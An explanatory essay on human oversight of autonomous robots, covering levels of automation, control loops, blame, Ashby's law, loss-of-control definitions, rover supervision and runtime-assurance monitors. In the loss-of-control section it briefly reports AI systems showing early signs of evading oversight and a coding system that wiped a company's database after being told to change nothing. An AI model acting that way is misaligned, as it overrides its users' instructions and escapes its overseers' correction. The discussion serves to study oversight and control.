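# Human oversight of robots that are given goals and choose their own actions

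## What changes when people set goals and stop steering

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, then chooses and carries out physical actions to pursue a goal that a person has set. Driverless taxis are the best-known kind. Others carry parcels along pavements, survey farmland from the air, drive across Mars or shoot down incoming missiles. Human oversight is a loose term for the ways people can still direct such a machine, stop it, check on it and put things right afterwards. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether people still control a machine they no longer steer, and about who should answer for the harm it does.

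### One delivery robot, four arrangements

For example, a small wheeled robot is carrying groceries from a shop to a customer half a mile away. Halfway there, a parked van blocks the pavement.

Suppose first that a worker in an office steers the robot by joystick, which engineers call teleoperation. She sees a van in the picture from the robot's camera, decides to go round it by the road, and pushes the stick. The motors only carry out her hand movements, so if the video link drops, nobody is steering the robot.

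Suppose the robot now has a computer that can recognise a van and plan a way round it. The robot stops, shows its plan on the worker's screen and waits. She clicks "yes" and it drives the path. The robot senses and acts, and the worker formally makes the decision, but she depends on the robot for her view of the street. If its software has missed a child behind the van, the plan she approves doesn't account for the child.

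In the next arrangement, the robot senses, decides and acts without asking the worker. It goes round the van while she watches with a stop button, and she can intervene only if she reacts in time. If she is inattentive, the robot drives into the road, whereas it would have stayed on the pavement when it needed her approval.

A shop assistant types an address into a delivery robot, shuts the lid and goes back to the till. The robot does all the sensing, deciding and acting until it reaches the door. Its trip is still shaped by decisions people made earlier about the address, the top speed and whether the robot may ever leave the pavement.

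Real machines mix these arrangements. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "variable autonomy" for systems in which a person can take or hand back some or all control during operation. A delivery robot of this kind might cross open pavement alone, ask for approval at the van and let a person steer it with a joystick at a building site.

### The control loop and the person's place in it

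A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. This repeated cycle is a control loop. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides it into sensing, decision-making and intervention, which repeat until the system reaches its goal. The delivery robot has several such loops, one inside another. A fast one keeps the wheels straight, a slower one gets the robot around obstacles, and an even slower one gets the shop's orders out by evening. A worker who stops steering with the joystick no longer takes part in the fast loops but may still take part in the slow ones.

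In supervisory control, a person sets goals, monitors the machine and sometimes intervenes, while the machine uses feedback to control its actions from moment to moment. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied this for remotely operated undersea vehicles, where murky water and delayed signals made continuous steering hard. Robot arms of the period could already work this way to a limited extent. An operator taught the arm to grip a nut, turn it and pull. If the arm met strong resistance when it pulled, the nut was still on the bolt, and the arm turned it again. After teaching the arm, the operator only had to press one button, and could stop the arm or take over the controls at any point.

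The most familiar terms for human oversight, especially in arguments about weapons, place the person in, on or out of the loop. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defines an in-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and uses force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does both by itself, under an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon does both with no human input or interaction. *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots* (Nahavandi, 2017) gives the Patriot missile defence system as an in-the-loop example, because it picks a target by human-written rules but holds fire until an operator confirms. Its on-the-loop example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun with an abort button. Once someone has switched it on, the Phalanx finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles.

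These terms are used less consistently than the definitions suggest. For Methnani and colleagues, a person in the loop influences every decision cycle, while Nahavandi's in-the-loop robot works alone for a stretch, then halts and waits for orders. "Autonomous" does not always mean that the person is out of the loop either. The Asser Institute's *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* counts weapons with a human override as one type of autonomous weapon. All these labels describe a person's role in the control process, but not whether she can actually intervene. Human Rights Watch recognized this problem early and classed an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the person was effectively out of the loop.

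### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank also proposed a scale that people still cite after nearly fifty years. The table paraphrases a widely used later summary of the scale and adds what each level would mean for the robot at the van.

| Level | What the computer does | The robot at the van |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help | The worker does everything |
| 2 | Offers all the options | It displays every way round |
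| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It displays the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one | It displays one, and the worker drives it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It goes after a click |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It counts down five seconds and goes |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It goes, then sends a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It goes, and the worker can look up the detour |
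| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It goes, and reports only what its software rates as worth reporting |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It goes, and nothing the worker does has any effect |

The joystick is level 1 and step-by-step approval is level 5. The stop button doesn't fit the scale well. It resembles the veto at level 6, except that the worker can use it after the robot has started to move. A robot given only a destination could be anywhere from level 7 to level 10, depending on what it reports and to whom.

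The main criticism is that a single number doesn't show which part of the job the person has handed over. Two robots could both be at level 5, for example. One sends raw video, the worker marks the obstacles, and the software then draws a route for her to approve. The other finds the obstacles on its own and shows her a clean map with the route drawn on it. Both wait for her approval, so they are given the same level. But if the software mistakes a child for a bollard, only the worker who sees the raw video has much chance of noticing.

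In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so that a designer can decide how far to automate each. They also warned that automation changes what people do and does not simply take work away from them. For example, a driver who now approves a robot's routes all day has a different job, which is to judge the robot's driving from whatever the screen shows her.

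Sheridan co-wrote both the scale and the repair. In a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he explains that the scale was a reply to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and that he and Verplank never meant it as a design guide. That seems a fair defence of the 1978 report, but less so of people who have since used the levels as if they measured how much control a person has.

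In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) raise a more basic objection, which also applies to the in/on/out labels. People who think in levels usually assume a single loop, with the person either inside or outside it, and focus on the moments of deciding and acting. Manheim and Homewood trace the known failures of supervision mostly to an earlier step, working out what kind of situation this is. The military strategist John Boyd called that step "orient" in his observe, orient, decide, act cycle, and placed most of the complexity there. The worker who approves a route past a child she can't see makes no error in deciding, but she is wrong about what is on the street.

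### Control before, during and after operation

The shop assistant who types in an address and walks away has no control over the robot during the trip. Whether anyone has control at all depends on what else counts as control.

John McDermid, a safety engineer, takes a broad view of human control in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019). People can intervene during operation, he writes, if they have the time, knowledge and skill, and the knowledge should come from somewhere other than the machine. Otherwise they will just click "OK" at whatever it proposes. Where they cannot intervene, they exercise control beforehand by deciding whether to let the system operate. That decision may rest on an automatic off switch, like the one that suspends trading on a stock exchange when a share price leaves a set range. But switching off is not always safe. A driverless car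 at speed has to keep driving until it reaches a minimal risk condition, such as standing still at the roadside. McDermid estimates that this takes a few tens of seconds for a car and possibly several days for a ship that must reach port. When people can do less during operation, they need stronger evidence beforehand that the machine will operate safely.

McDermid concludes that human control is always possible. This is true on his definition, since someone can always refuse to deploy the robot, but that option does little to protect a pedestrian once the robot is in use.

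The work people do after a robot has acted, such as reading the logs, compensating the injured, reporting near misses and patching the software, is harder to classify. Manheim and Homewood use "control" only for operational measures taken before or during use to prevent failures. They call review after the event "oversight", along with policy and governance work, and point out that oversight can prevent failures only through some control. Other writers count later review as a form of control too. The choice of word matters in practice because a company might claim to satisfy a law that demands "human oversight" by reading its robots' logs once a month, with nobody able to stop a robot on the street. For the robot at the van, the company sets the speed limit before the trip, the stop button works during it, and the log review comes afterwards, so the review can affect the next trip at the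 earliest.

Writers on AI also disagree about what "control" means. Many use it to mean the ability to constrain the machine. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and add that one party can have control while another has lost it. By their definition, a shop whose groceries arrive on time is in control of its deliveries, even if nobody there knows which streets the robot took. A worker who can stop the robot at any time can constrain it, but does not control the deliveries if they never arrive.

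### Who is to blame, who must explain and who pays

Responsibility, accountability and liability often fall on the same person, so people use the words interchangeably. In the following invented accident, they fall on different people.

The robot pulls out round the van at dusk, hits a cyclist and breaks his wrist. A manager at the manufacturer had seen tests in which the robot misjudged bicycles in poor light, and had released the software anyway. She is responsible, in the sense of being a proper target of blame, because she knew of the danger, could have waited, and made a choice that led to the injury.

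The company that runs the robots did not know about the tests. But the city licenses the company, and calls in the company's head of operations to explain why the fleet was out at dusk. If his answers are poor, the city can suspend the permit. He is accountable, even if he did nothing wrong, because he owes an explanation to someone who can impose consequences.

In this imaginary city, the law makes a robot's registered owner pay for any injury the robot causes, regardless of fault. The grocery shop owns the robot, so the shop must pay the cyclist's bill, even though all it did was supply an address.

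"Responsibility" can also mean a forward-looking duty to see that something goes well, which is how Methnani and colleagues mostly use the word. The manager had that duty before she was to blame for anything. Suppose instead that the tests had been sound and everyone had taken reasonable care, but the robot still hit the cyclist. The head of operations must still explain and the shop must still pay, but it is no longer clear that anyone deserves blame. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when blame still seems called for in such a case.

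### Robots that already work this way

Driverless taxis are the most advanced public example of people setting a goal and leaving the steering to a machine. The passenger names a destination and the car drives there. Distant staff can advise the car when it gets stuck (remote assistance), but they do not steer it. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, as DiMauro reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). In February, Waymo (2026) reported more than 400,000 rides a week. By 17 November, a spokesperson put the figure at over half a million, according to the forecasting firm FutureSearch, which also puts the fleet's driverless travel at 6 million miles a week by late that month. In California alone, the cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s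 California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, notes that nearly half the miles they now drive there carry no passenger. On those miles, nobody is in the car to call for help.

Many drones fly themselves between points that a person has marked on a map. Rovers on other planets are few, but they have the greatest need to steer themselves. A radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so a driver on Earth with a joystick would be steering by old pictures.

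Whether autonomous weapons already exist depends on the definition. In 2012 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, although their precursors did. Its more recent page, *Killer Robots*, defines autonomous weapons as those in which sensor processing selects the target. By that definition, some have existed for years, within limits on their type, their surroundings and how long they operate. By 2015 at least 30 countries had defensive systems with a mode in which the machine engages targets under human supervision, for attacks too fast for a human to respond to.

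### Five positions

People who look at these machines come to five main conclusions about control and blame, and some hold more than one of them.

One view is that people lose control once a robot that chooses its own actions outpaces its supervisor, who then has fewer possible responses than there are ways for the situation to go wrong. Another is that people keep control because they still choose the goals and build in the limits. A third is that no one can fairly be blamed when such a robot does harm that nobody intended or could have foreseen. Defenders of "meaningful human control" reply that people can stay responsible without steering, provided that the robot's behaviour responds to human reasons and that someone understands the robot well enough to accept responsibility for the result. The last view is that whoever puts the robot to use should answer for what it does because they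 benefit from it.

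## The view that control is lost when the machine outpaces its supervisor

A delivery robot can change course several times before the worker watching it notices a problem and presses the stop button. Some people conclude that she no longer controls it. The best arguments for this view come from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and most are more than fifty years old.

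### Wiener on speed and purpose

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960) that people can lose control of a machine because it works much faster than they do. He granted that they may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but they may only understand what it did long after it has finished. In his example, by the time a driver sees a danger and brakes, the car may already have run into a wall. Wiener was arguing against a popular belief that a machine produces only what people put into it, and that they can therefore always step in and change what it is doing.

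People can lose control of a machine that isn't cleverer than they are. Wiener pointed to IBM's checkers program, which used past games to adjust how it evaluated positions. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer, though it was still clumsy in the endgame.

An off switch only helps if someone knows when to press it. Wiener compared the supervisor to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who can't stand up because he can't feel where his limbs are, even though his muscles work. The worker supervising the delivery robot may have a working stop button but see nothing on her screen that gives her a reason to press it.

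Wiener also worried that people would give machines the wrong goal. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation when factory machinery kills his son. Wiener thought automated machines could carry out instructions just as literally. If a bottle factory's program maximises output, the owner may go bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The harm in this example comes from the owner realising too late that he asked for the wrong thing, not from the machine's speed.

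Being unable to intervene in time and giving the machine the wrong goal are problems that make each other worse. Wiener argued that if people can't step in before the action is complete, they need to be certain that the machine's goal is what they actually want, and not just "a colorful imitation of it". Suppose a company sets its delivery robots to minimise average delivery time, and the software finds that cutting across the road saves forty seconds. An alert supervisor would see this on the first day and have someone change the goal. Without such a supervisor, the robots keep crossing until somebody reads the logs or a driver hits one.

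### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will of its own and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what people have put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

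A robot's goals come from people, which matters when someone has to answer for harm, but Wiener's argument doesn't depend on the machine having a will. The bottle factory has none, and it ruins its owner by doing exactly what he asked. Samuel's "subsidiary" intentions also cover a great deal, because a programmer can write rules without foreseeing everything that follows from them, as happened when Samuel's own program beat him with moves he hadn't thought of.

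Samuel never changed his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, comments drafted two decades later, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's concern an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears largely unjustified, given how much good computers had done. That was reasonable for the computers of 1981, few of which moved around among people. Samuel also noted that Wiener had been relaxed about automation in 1952 partly because he expected computers to stay simple, and had not foreseen how fast and complex they would become. In a revised version, Samuel added that these developments would have made Wiener's obsession worse.

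### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Wiener argued from examples, but W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, had already proved a general limit on controllers in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He called it the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of possibilities someone can tell apart.

Ashby presents it as a game. An opponent picks a disturbance, which is a row in a table. The regulator sees the choice and picks a response, which is a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome. This is his smallest example, with the responses relabelled:

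| Disturbance | Response X | Response Y | Response Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

A regulator who wants outcome *a* can always get it by answering disturbance 1 with response Y, 2 with X and 3 with Z. If she loses response Z, she can no longer guarantee *a*, because disturbance 3 can then lead only to *b* or *c*.

The law rests on one assumption: no outcome appears twice in the same column. In other words, if the regulator keeps giving the same response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each outcome can then appear at most once per column, so a table with three columns contains it at most three times. If there are nine disturbances, the regulator needs at least nine divided by three, or three, different outcomes to cover them all. Measured in logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

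outcome variety ≥ disturbance variety − regulator variety

Suppose a delivery robot can get into 1,000 distinguishable situations, and its supervisor has four commands: stop, carry on, wait and return to the shop. Even if she always chooses perfectly, at least 1,000 ÷ 4 = 250 different outcomes remain. Doubling her commands to eight would still leave at least 125. She would need 1,000 commands to guarantee a single outcome.

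The supervisor can only do this well if she knows which situation the robot is in. Ashby showed that a regulator's power can't exceed its capacity to carry information. In one of his exercises, a ship's bridge can signal one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and set the wheel to one of fifty positions every second, which is about 6.3 bits per second. A supervisor who can send one of four commands every ten seconds transmits only 0.2 bits per second. This comparison quantifies Wiener's point about speed, since a slower supervisor can transmit less variety per second, however good her judgement.

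### How far the law reaches

Ashby pointed out that no experiment or invention can overturn the law, because it is a fact about how symbols can fit in a table. But robots often don't fit the law's assumption. For example, if the supervisor only cares whether anyone gets hurt, "stop" may give the same outcome whether the robot is facing a van, a dog or an open manhole.

Ashby extended the law to cover cases where the same outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column. The minimum number of outcomes then shrinks by a factor of *k*, and log *k* comes off the right-hand side of the inequality. In the example of 1,000 situations and four commands, a *k* of 250 brings the minimum down to one, so the law no longer rules out complete success. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference page, attributes this kind of reduction to "buffering". Ashby's example of a passive defence is a tortoise's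 shell, which turns many blows into much the same small disturbance. A soft bumper and a walking-pace speed limit do something similar for a robot.

The law also concerns the number of outcomes, regardless of whether they are good or bad. For Ashby, a regulator succeeds if every outcome falls within an acceptable set. If the 250 outcomes are slightly different arrival times, all before dinner, every one of them will be acceptable to the shop.

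The argument also depends on who counts as the regulator. The robot's software can choose among thousands of paths, and it deals with most of what happens on the street before the supervisor hears of it. Together, the supervisor and the robot may have all the variety they need, which makes the law a reason to automate. But when the software goes wrong, the robot becomes one of the things she has to regulate. If it misjudges bicycles at dusk, everything it might do next is a disturbance, and she has only four commands to respond with. The best version of the argument from variety is that the range of actions that helps a robot cope with the street also gives it more ways to go wrong.

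The danger when a robot outpaces its supervisor depends mostly on whether it can stop safely. On a pavement it nearly always can, so a stop command is enough for most mistakes. On a level crossing or in the air, the supervisor has to find the right response for the particular situation in time. Chin and colleagues list insufficient variety as one way people lose control, and they count too little time to react and too short a reach as forms of it.

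### Does a supervisor have to understand the robot?

If the title of Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) is right, a supervisor who has no model of a robot can't regulate it well. Few people have a good model of what a robot's learned software will do.

The theorem itself proves less. Conant and Ashby assume that each situation has a fixed probability and that the situation and the response together determine the outcome. They call a regulator optimal if it keeps the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how spread out and unpredictable they are, as low as possible. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gave different responses to the same situation, with different outcomes. It could make the results more predictable by shifting towards whichever outcome was already more common overall, so it wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator can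 therefore mix only responses that lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them. This leaves a rule that assigns one response to each situation, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

That is a very weak sense of "model". If stopping the robot always leads to the same outcome, a worker who presses stop whatever she sees is an optimal regulator, and her rule counts as a "model" of the street even though she may know nothing about it. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) makes a similar complaint, and adds that the proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state perfectly. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, though they considered these needlessly complicated.

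Wentworth also worked out when a regulator does need a model. It must make optimal decisions, receive information in stages, and need to store as little of it as possible, and the later information must determine which of many different problems it faces. The best thing to store is then a summary of how likely each state of the system is. The regulator's position is a bit like that of a worker who watches a robot for ten minutes without knowing what she'll have to help it with. But the result is about optimal regulators, and she only has to do well enough.

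Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, dropped the requirement that a regulator be optimal. Theirs only has to keep things within an acceptable range, like a thermostat that holds a room between 19 and 25°C. They proved that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. However, the beliefs may be trivial, and they are partly the observer's way of describing the system. So none of these theorems shows that a supervisor must understand a robot's software to control it.

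A less famous part of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper seems more useful here. It distinguishes regulators that react to errors from regulators that react to the causes of errors. When a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain generates heat. Nerves in the skin detect cold air sooner, so the cow can respond before its temperature drops. A regulator that waits for errors can never remove them entirely. A worker who presses stop when the robot swerves has the same limitation, but one who sees the cyclist coming may be able to prevent the swerve. To do that, she needs a good view of the street, enough time, and perhaps only a rough idea of how the robot behaves.

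### What people now mean by loss of control

Present-day writers on AI mostly use "loss of control" for something much more serious than a robot in the road. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for cases in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report, published in February 2026, judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, but not at the level required for such a loss. It also reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely one is. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same definition because it excludes everything short of catastrophe.

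*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts control as lost only when there is "no clear path to regaining control". It adds that this could happen by accident or because people deliberately release a highly autonomous system.

Other definitions require less for control to count as lost. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares several. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues think this already happens, and cite a coding system that wiped a company's database after its user told it to change nothing. In aviation, "loss of control" can simply mean that a remote pilot cannot command a drone.

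Stix and colleagues rate loss-of-control events by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), using economic cost as a stand-in for both. "Deviation" covers harm that is fairly easy to contain and costs less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US government risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control is very damaging and hard, but still possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works, but only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. The lowest estimate was about $30 billion, so this literature barely covers harms on the scale of street accidents.

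Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, is closer to Wiener. Chin and colleagues summarise the central problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) as making sure that a capable machine's objectives match human intentions. Stix and colleagues note that Russell's later definition of the problem requires only a "sufficiently capable machine", not one more intelligent than people. Even a machine with quite limited ability can do harm if its objective is mis-specified, as the bottle factory shows.

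### A robot of limited ability

Suppose a delivery robot loses its radio link, keeps driving for three minutes and knocks down a cyclist, and a passer-by then lifts it off the road. Whether anyone lost control depends heavily on the definition of "loss of control".

| Definition | What counts as losing control | The runaway robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aviation usage | The remote pilot can't command the aircraft | Yes, by analogy |
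| EU code of practice | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Fits the wording, but the code is for general-purpose models |
| Stix and colleagues | Three degrees, by severity and persistence | Deviation, the mildest |
| Russell | The machine's objective departs from what people intend | No, if only the link failed; yes, if a goal of fast delivery sent it into the road |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No |

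The robot can't copy itself, hide from its owner or recharge without help, so this accident isn't a small version of an AI takeover. Fleets are a harder case, because thousands of machines may share one fault. Even so, a software error in all of Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars would have to do about $350,000 of damage per car to reach the $1.4 billion threshold. That is possible, but only if the company failed to ground the fleet for some time.

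Definitions based on regaining control also miss the case that worried Wiener most, in which a machine's actions are fast and irrevocable. The passer-by regained control of the robot easily, but by then the cyclist was on the ground. Stix and colleagues explicitly compare persistence to stopping a row of dominoes from falling further, not to standing the fallen ones up again. By that measure, a weapon that fires once at the wrong target and then obeys every order would hardly count as a loss of control. For robots of limited ability, it seems more useful to ask whether someone could have stepped in before the harm was done. Answering that requires experiments on how quickly people notice and react, as well as cybernetics.

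### Did people ever have this control?

Chin and colleagues mention an objection, which they attribute to Lee (2021), that people can't lose control they never had. The objection has some force here. Before buying a robot, the shopkeeper might have sent a teenager on a bicycle. She couldn't steer him or see his journey, and she had only a few commands, such as "go" and "hurry up". Ashby's law applies to her just as it does to the robot's supervisor. If having too few commands means losing control, employers had already lost it before computers existed.

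Wiener partly anticipated this. He thought trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster. He also compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters. He wrote that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together.

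The teenager, however, already knows that a child's life matters more than the groceries, and he can see when an order has become stupid and ignore it. Someone has to build whatever the robot needs of this knowledge and judgment into it, and may leave something out. So the comparison weakens the argument from variety more than Wiener's argument about purpose.

The objection is also weaker where a robot replaces a machine that somebody steered. The worker with the joystick could turn the wheels away from a cyclist, as long as the video link held. If her employer gives her a stop button instead, she loses that ability, even if the robot drives better and delivers groceries on time more often.

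## The view that control survives in goals and built-in limits

The worker who gave up her joystick for a stop button can no longer steer the robot, but her employer can still decide where it goes, how fast it may drive and what it must never do. Some people think that is enough, because they believe people control a robot through the goals they set and the limits they build into it, and that it matters much less who steers.

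### Setting goals and achieving them

Chin and colleagues have worked this view out in the most detail. On their definition, control requires being able to set and achieve goals that aren't foregone conclusions, so nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it to happen. Their running example is a delivery company with human truck drivers. The company sets routes and deadlines and perhaps pays a bonus for meeting them. It is in control if the parcels reliably arrive, even though it doesn't steer the trucks or decide how to lift a parcel out of the back.

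They give four conditions for control:

- The company can set goals, and change them when circumstances change.
- It has a working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- It has enough variety, in Ashby's sense, to cope with whatever gets in the way.
- The goals of the parts agree well enough with the goals of the whole.

Suppose a company that runs fifty delivery robots in a town has promised every customer dinner within forty minutes, and it starts to snow. The manager can still get the dinners delivered if she can change the promise to ninety minutes or move some orders to a van. If the ordering software accepts no other deadline, she is like the tourist in Chin and colleagues' example who won't leave a blocked road, so he misses his flight and loses his holiday.

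The control loop can break at any of its three steps. Snow may cover a camera, the route planner may keep choosing a blocked street, or the wheels may spin. Variety can also be insufficient in two ways. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice. For example, stronger motors wouldn't help a robot that is already powerful enough to climb a snowy kerb but whose software forbids it to climb kerbs.

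Goals can conflict between levels or between robots at the same level. Routing software that minimises delivery time works against the company's aim of not frightening pedestrians. Two robots that each choose the shortest route can meet head-on in the only cleared strip of pavement.

Suppose robot 12 is stuck in a snowdrift with a dead radio. The company has lost control of that robot, because nobody can make it do anything. But if the company sends a second bag of groceries by van and the customer eats on time, it is still in control of its deliveries. The company could also control every robot and still go bankrupt, rather like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory. This could happen if all fifty robots arrived on time every night, but the company lost £2 on each order and its contract forbade it to raise prices.

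I would not take much comfort from this definition alone, a cautious reader might say, and there is a good reason for that.

Chin and colleagues let whoever sets a goal decide what counts as "plausible" and "reliable", so a company can stay in control by lowering its goals. If its goal is no more than one injury a month, it is in control in a month when a robot breaks one cyclist's wrist, even though the cyclist had other goals. Chin and colleagues accept that control is always relative to a person and a level, so "people are still in control of the robots" means very little without specifying which people and which goals.

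### A day's work on Mars

Planetary rovers are probably the best example of this view. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars. The team on Earth typically sends a rover one plan for the Martian day, and the rover then works for hours before anyone learns how it went.

*Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, an online summary of Sheridan's later work, lists five steps in a supervisor's job: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. These steps describe supervision in general, but they fit a rover team well. The team plans when scientists pick a rock and engineers pick a way to reach it. It teaches by turning the plan into commands with conditions, such as stopping if the wheels slip more than a set amount. It monitors by reading the data the rover sends back, and intervenes by changing the next day's plan if something went wrong. The team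 also learns from problems. After the rover Opportunity spent about five weeks stuck in a sand ripple in 2005, its drivers had it check for slipping as it drove.

Sheridan adds diagnosing problems as a separate step in a list published by HFES, the professional society for human-factors researchers. With a Mars rover, this can take longer than any other step, because the engineers have to use whatever data the rover recorded to work out why it stopped.

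The team doesn't steer the rover during the drive, but the rover depends on the team every day for its plan, and it can follow a bad plan perfectly. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) concluded in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* that such systems can never be completely closed, because the supervisor must be able to set subgoals. They also warned that supervisory control depends on people's decisions and is vulnerable to their mistakes.

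How long a machine can safely go between checks depends on how reliable each of its steps is. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, give a simple formula for autonomous AI systems. Suppose each step has a probability of at least *p* of being right, provided that all the earlier steps were right. Then *L* steps in a row are all right with a probability of at least *p* multiplied by itself *L* times. If the team wants that probability to be at least *τ*, the longest run it can allow is

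L = ln τ ÷ ln p, rounded down.

If each step is 95% reliable (*p*) and the whole run must have at least a 50% chance of being right (*τ*), the machine can take 13 steps between checks. A rover team would want better odds. For a 90% chance, the rover can take only 10 steps, even if each is 99% reliable. Li and colleagues add that a check should also come before anything irreversible. For a rover, that might be driving down a slope it can't climb back up.

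Mars is in some ways an easy case because a rover has no traffic or pedestrians to avoid. When it isn't sure what to do, it can usually stop and wait for the next day's instructions. A robot on a pavement can't wait that long, because it has to deal with the people moving around it.

### Beer's answer to Ashby

Ashby's law seems to imply that a supervisor with four commands can't deal with a thousand situations. Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics to management, compared the law's place in management science to that of Newton's laws in physics. But he had also been the production controller of a steelworks, and he knew that managers don't deal with everything that happens on the shop floor.

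Beer (1989), in *The Viable System Model*, concluded from the law that a manager with less variety than the thing she manages can reduce the variety that reaches her, amplify her own, or do both. He thought that organisations able to survive on their own consist of smaller units that can also survive on their own, and so on down. Each unit deals with most of its own problems. According to cloudstreet-dev's *The Viable System Model*, an online chapter on Beer's work, if the units don't do this, the load moves up to managers who don't have the variety to handle it.

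Each robot in the fleet steers around dogs, bins and puddles by itself, and the supervisor hears only that robot 12 can't find a way through. She may need just four commands for the few situations that reach her.

Amplifying works if the unit can turn a short instruction into a lot of suitable behaviour. Beer's example is a map reference, which contains few symbols but can send someone across a country. An order to cut all costs by 10% does not amplify in this way. An address typed into a delivery robot works like the map reference, because the robot's software turns it into thousands of small movements.

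Giving the supervisor more information is a poor substitute for giving them more ways to act. Beer pointed out that psychiatrists had a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments, so the extra names did little to help them manage the illness. Similarly, a supervisor with twelve camera feeds and four commands may see many different problems but has few ways to respond.

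This is a good answer to the argument from variety as long as the robots handle their own problems well, but it is weaker when they don't, because the supervisor sees only what the software reports to her. If the software mistakes a child for a bollard, it deals with the situation locally and she never hears about it. Beer did limit local freedom, writing in a law quoted in nLab's *Stafford Beer* (2023) that the parts should have as much autonomy as possible "short of threatening the integrity of the whole". Engineers have to turn that limit into something a robot's computer can check many times a second.

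### A simple controller that can take over

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, twice ordered him over the radio to recover. As the instructor shouted the order a third time, an automatic system rolled the jet level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

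Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use this rescue to introduce runtime assurance. The instructor noticed the danger in time and knew what to do, but had no way to do it. The automatic system could do only one thing, but that was enough to carry out the rescue.

A runtime assurance system has a monitor and a backup controller. The main controller may be a person, an ordinary program or a neural network that nobody fully understands. The monitor lets the main controller's commands through as long as the backup could still keep the machine safe afterwards. If the backup is about to lose that ability, it takes over or changes the command. Engineers call the system a Simplex architecture if it simply switches between the two controllers. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex main controller and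 a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The second controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design.

Runtime assurance is attractive because engineers have to verify only the simple parts. They can replace the main controller every month without repeating the proof. This also partly answers the worry that nobody can control a robot without understanding its software, since the guarantee doesn't depend on how the main controller works. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller and don't regard runtime assurance as a substitute for that confidence.

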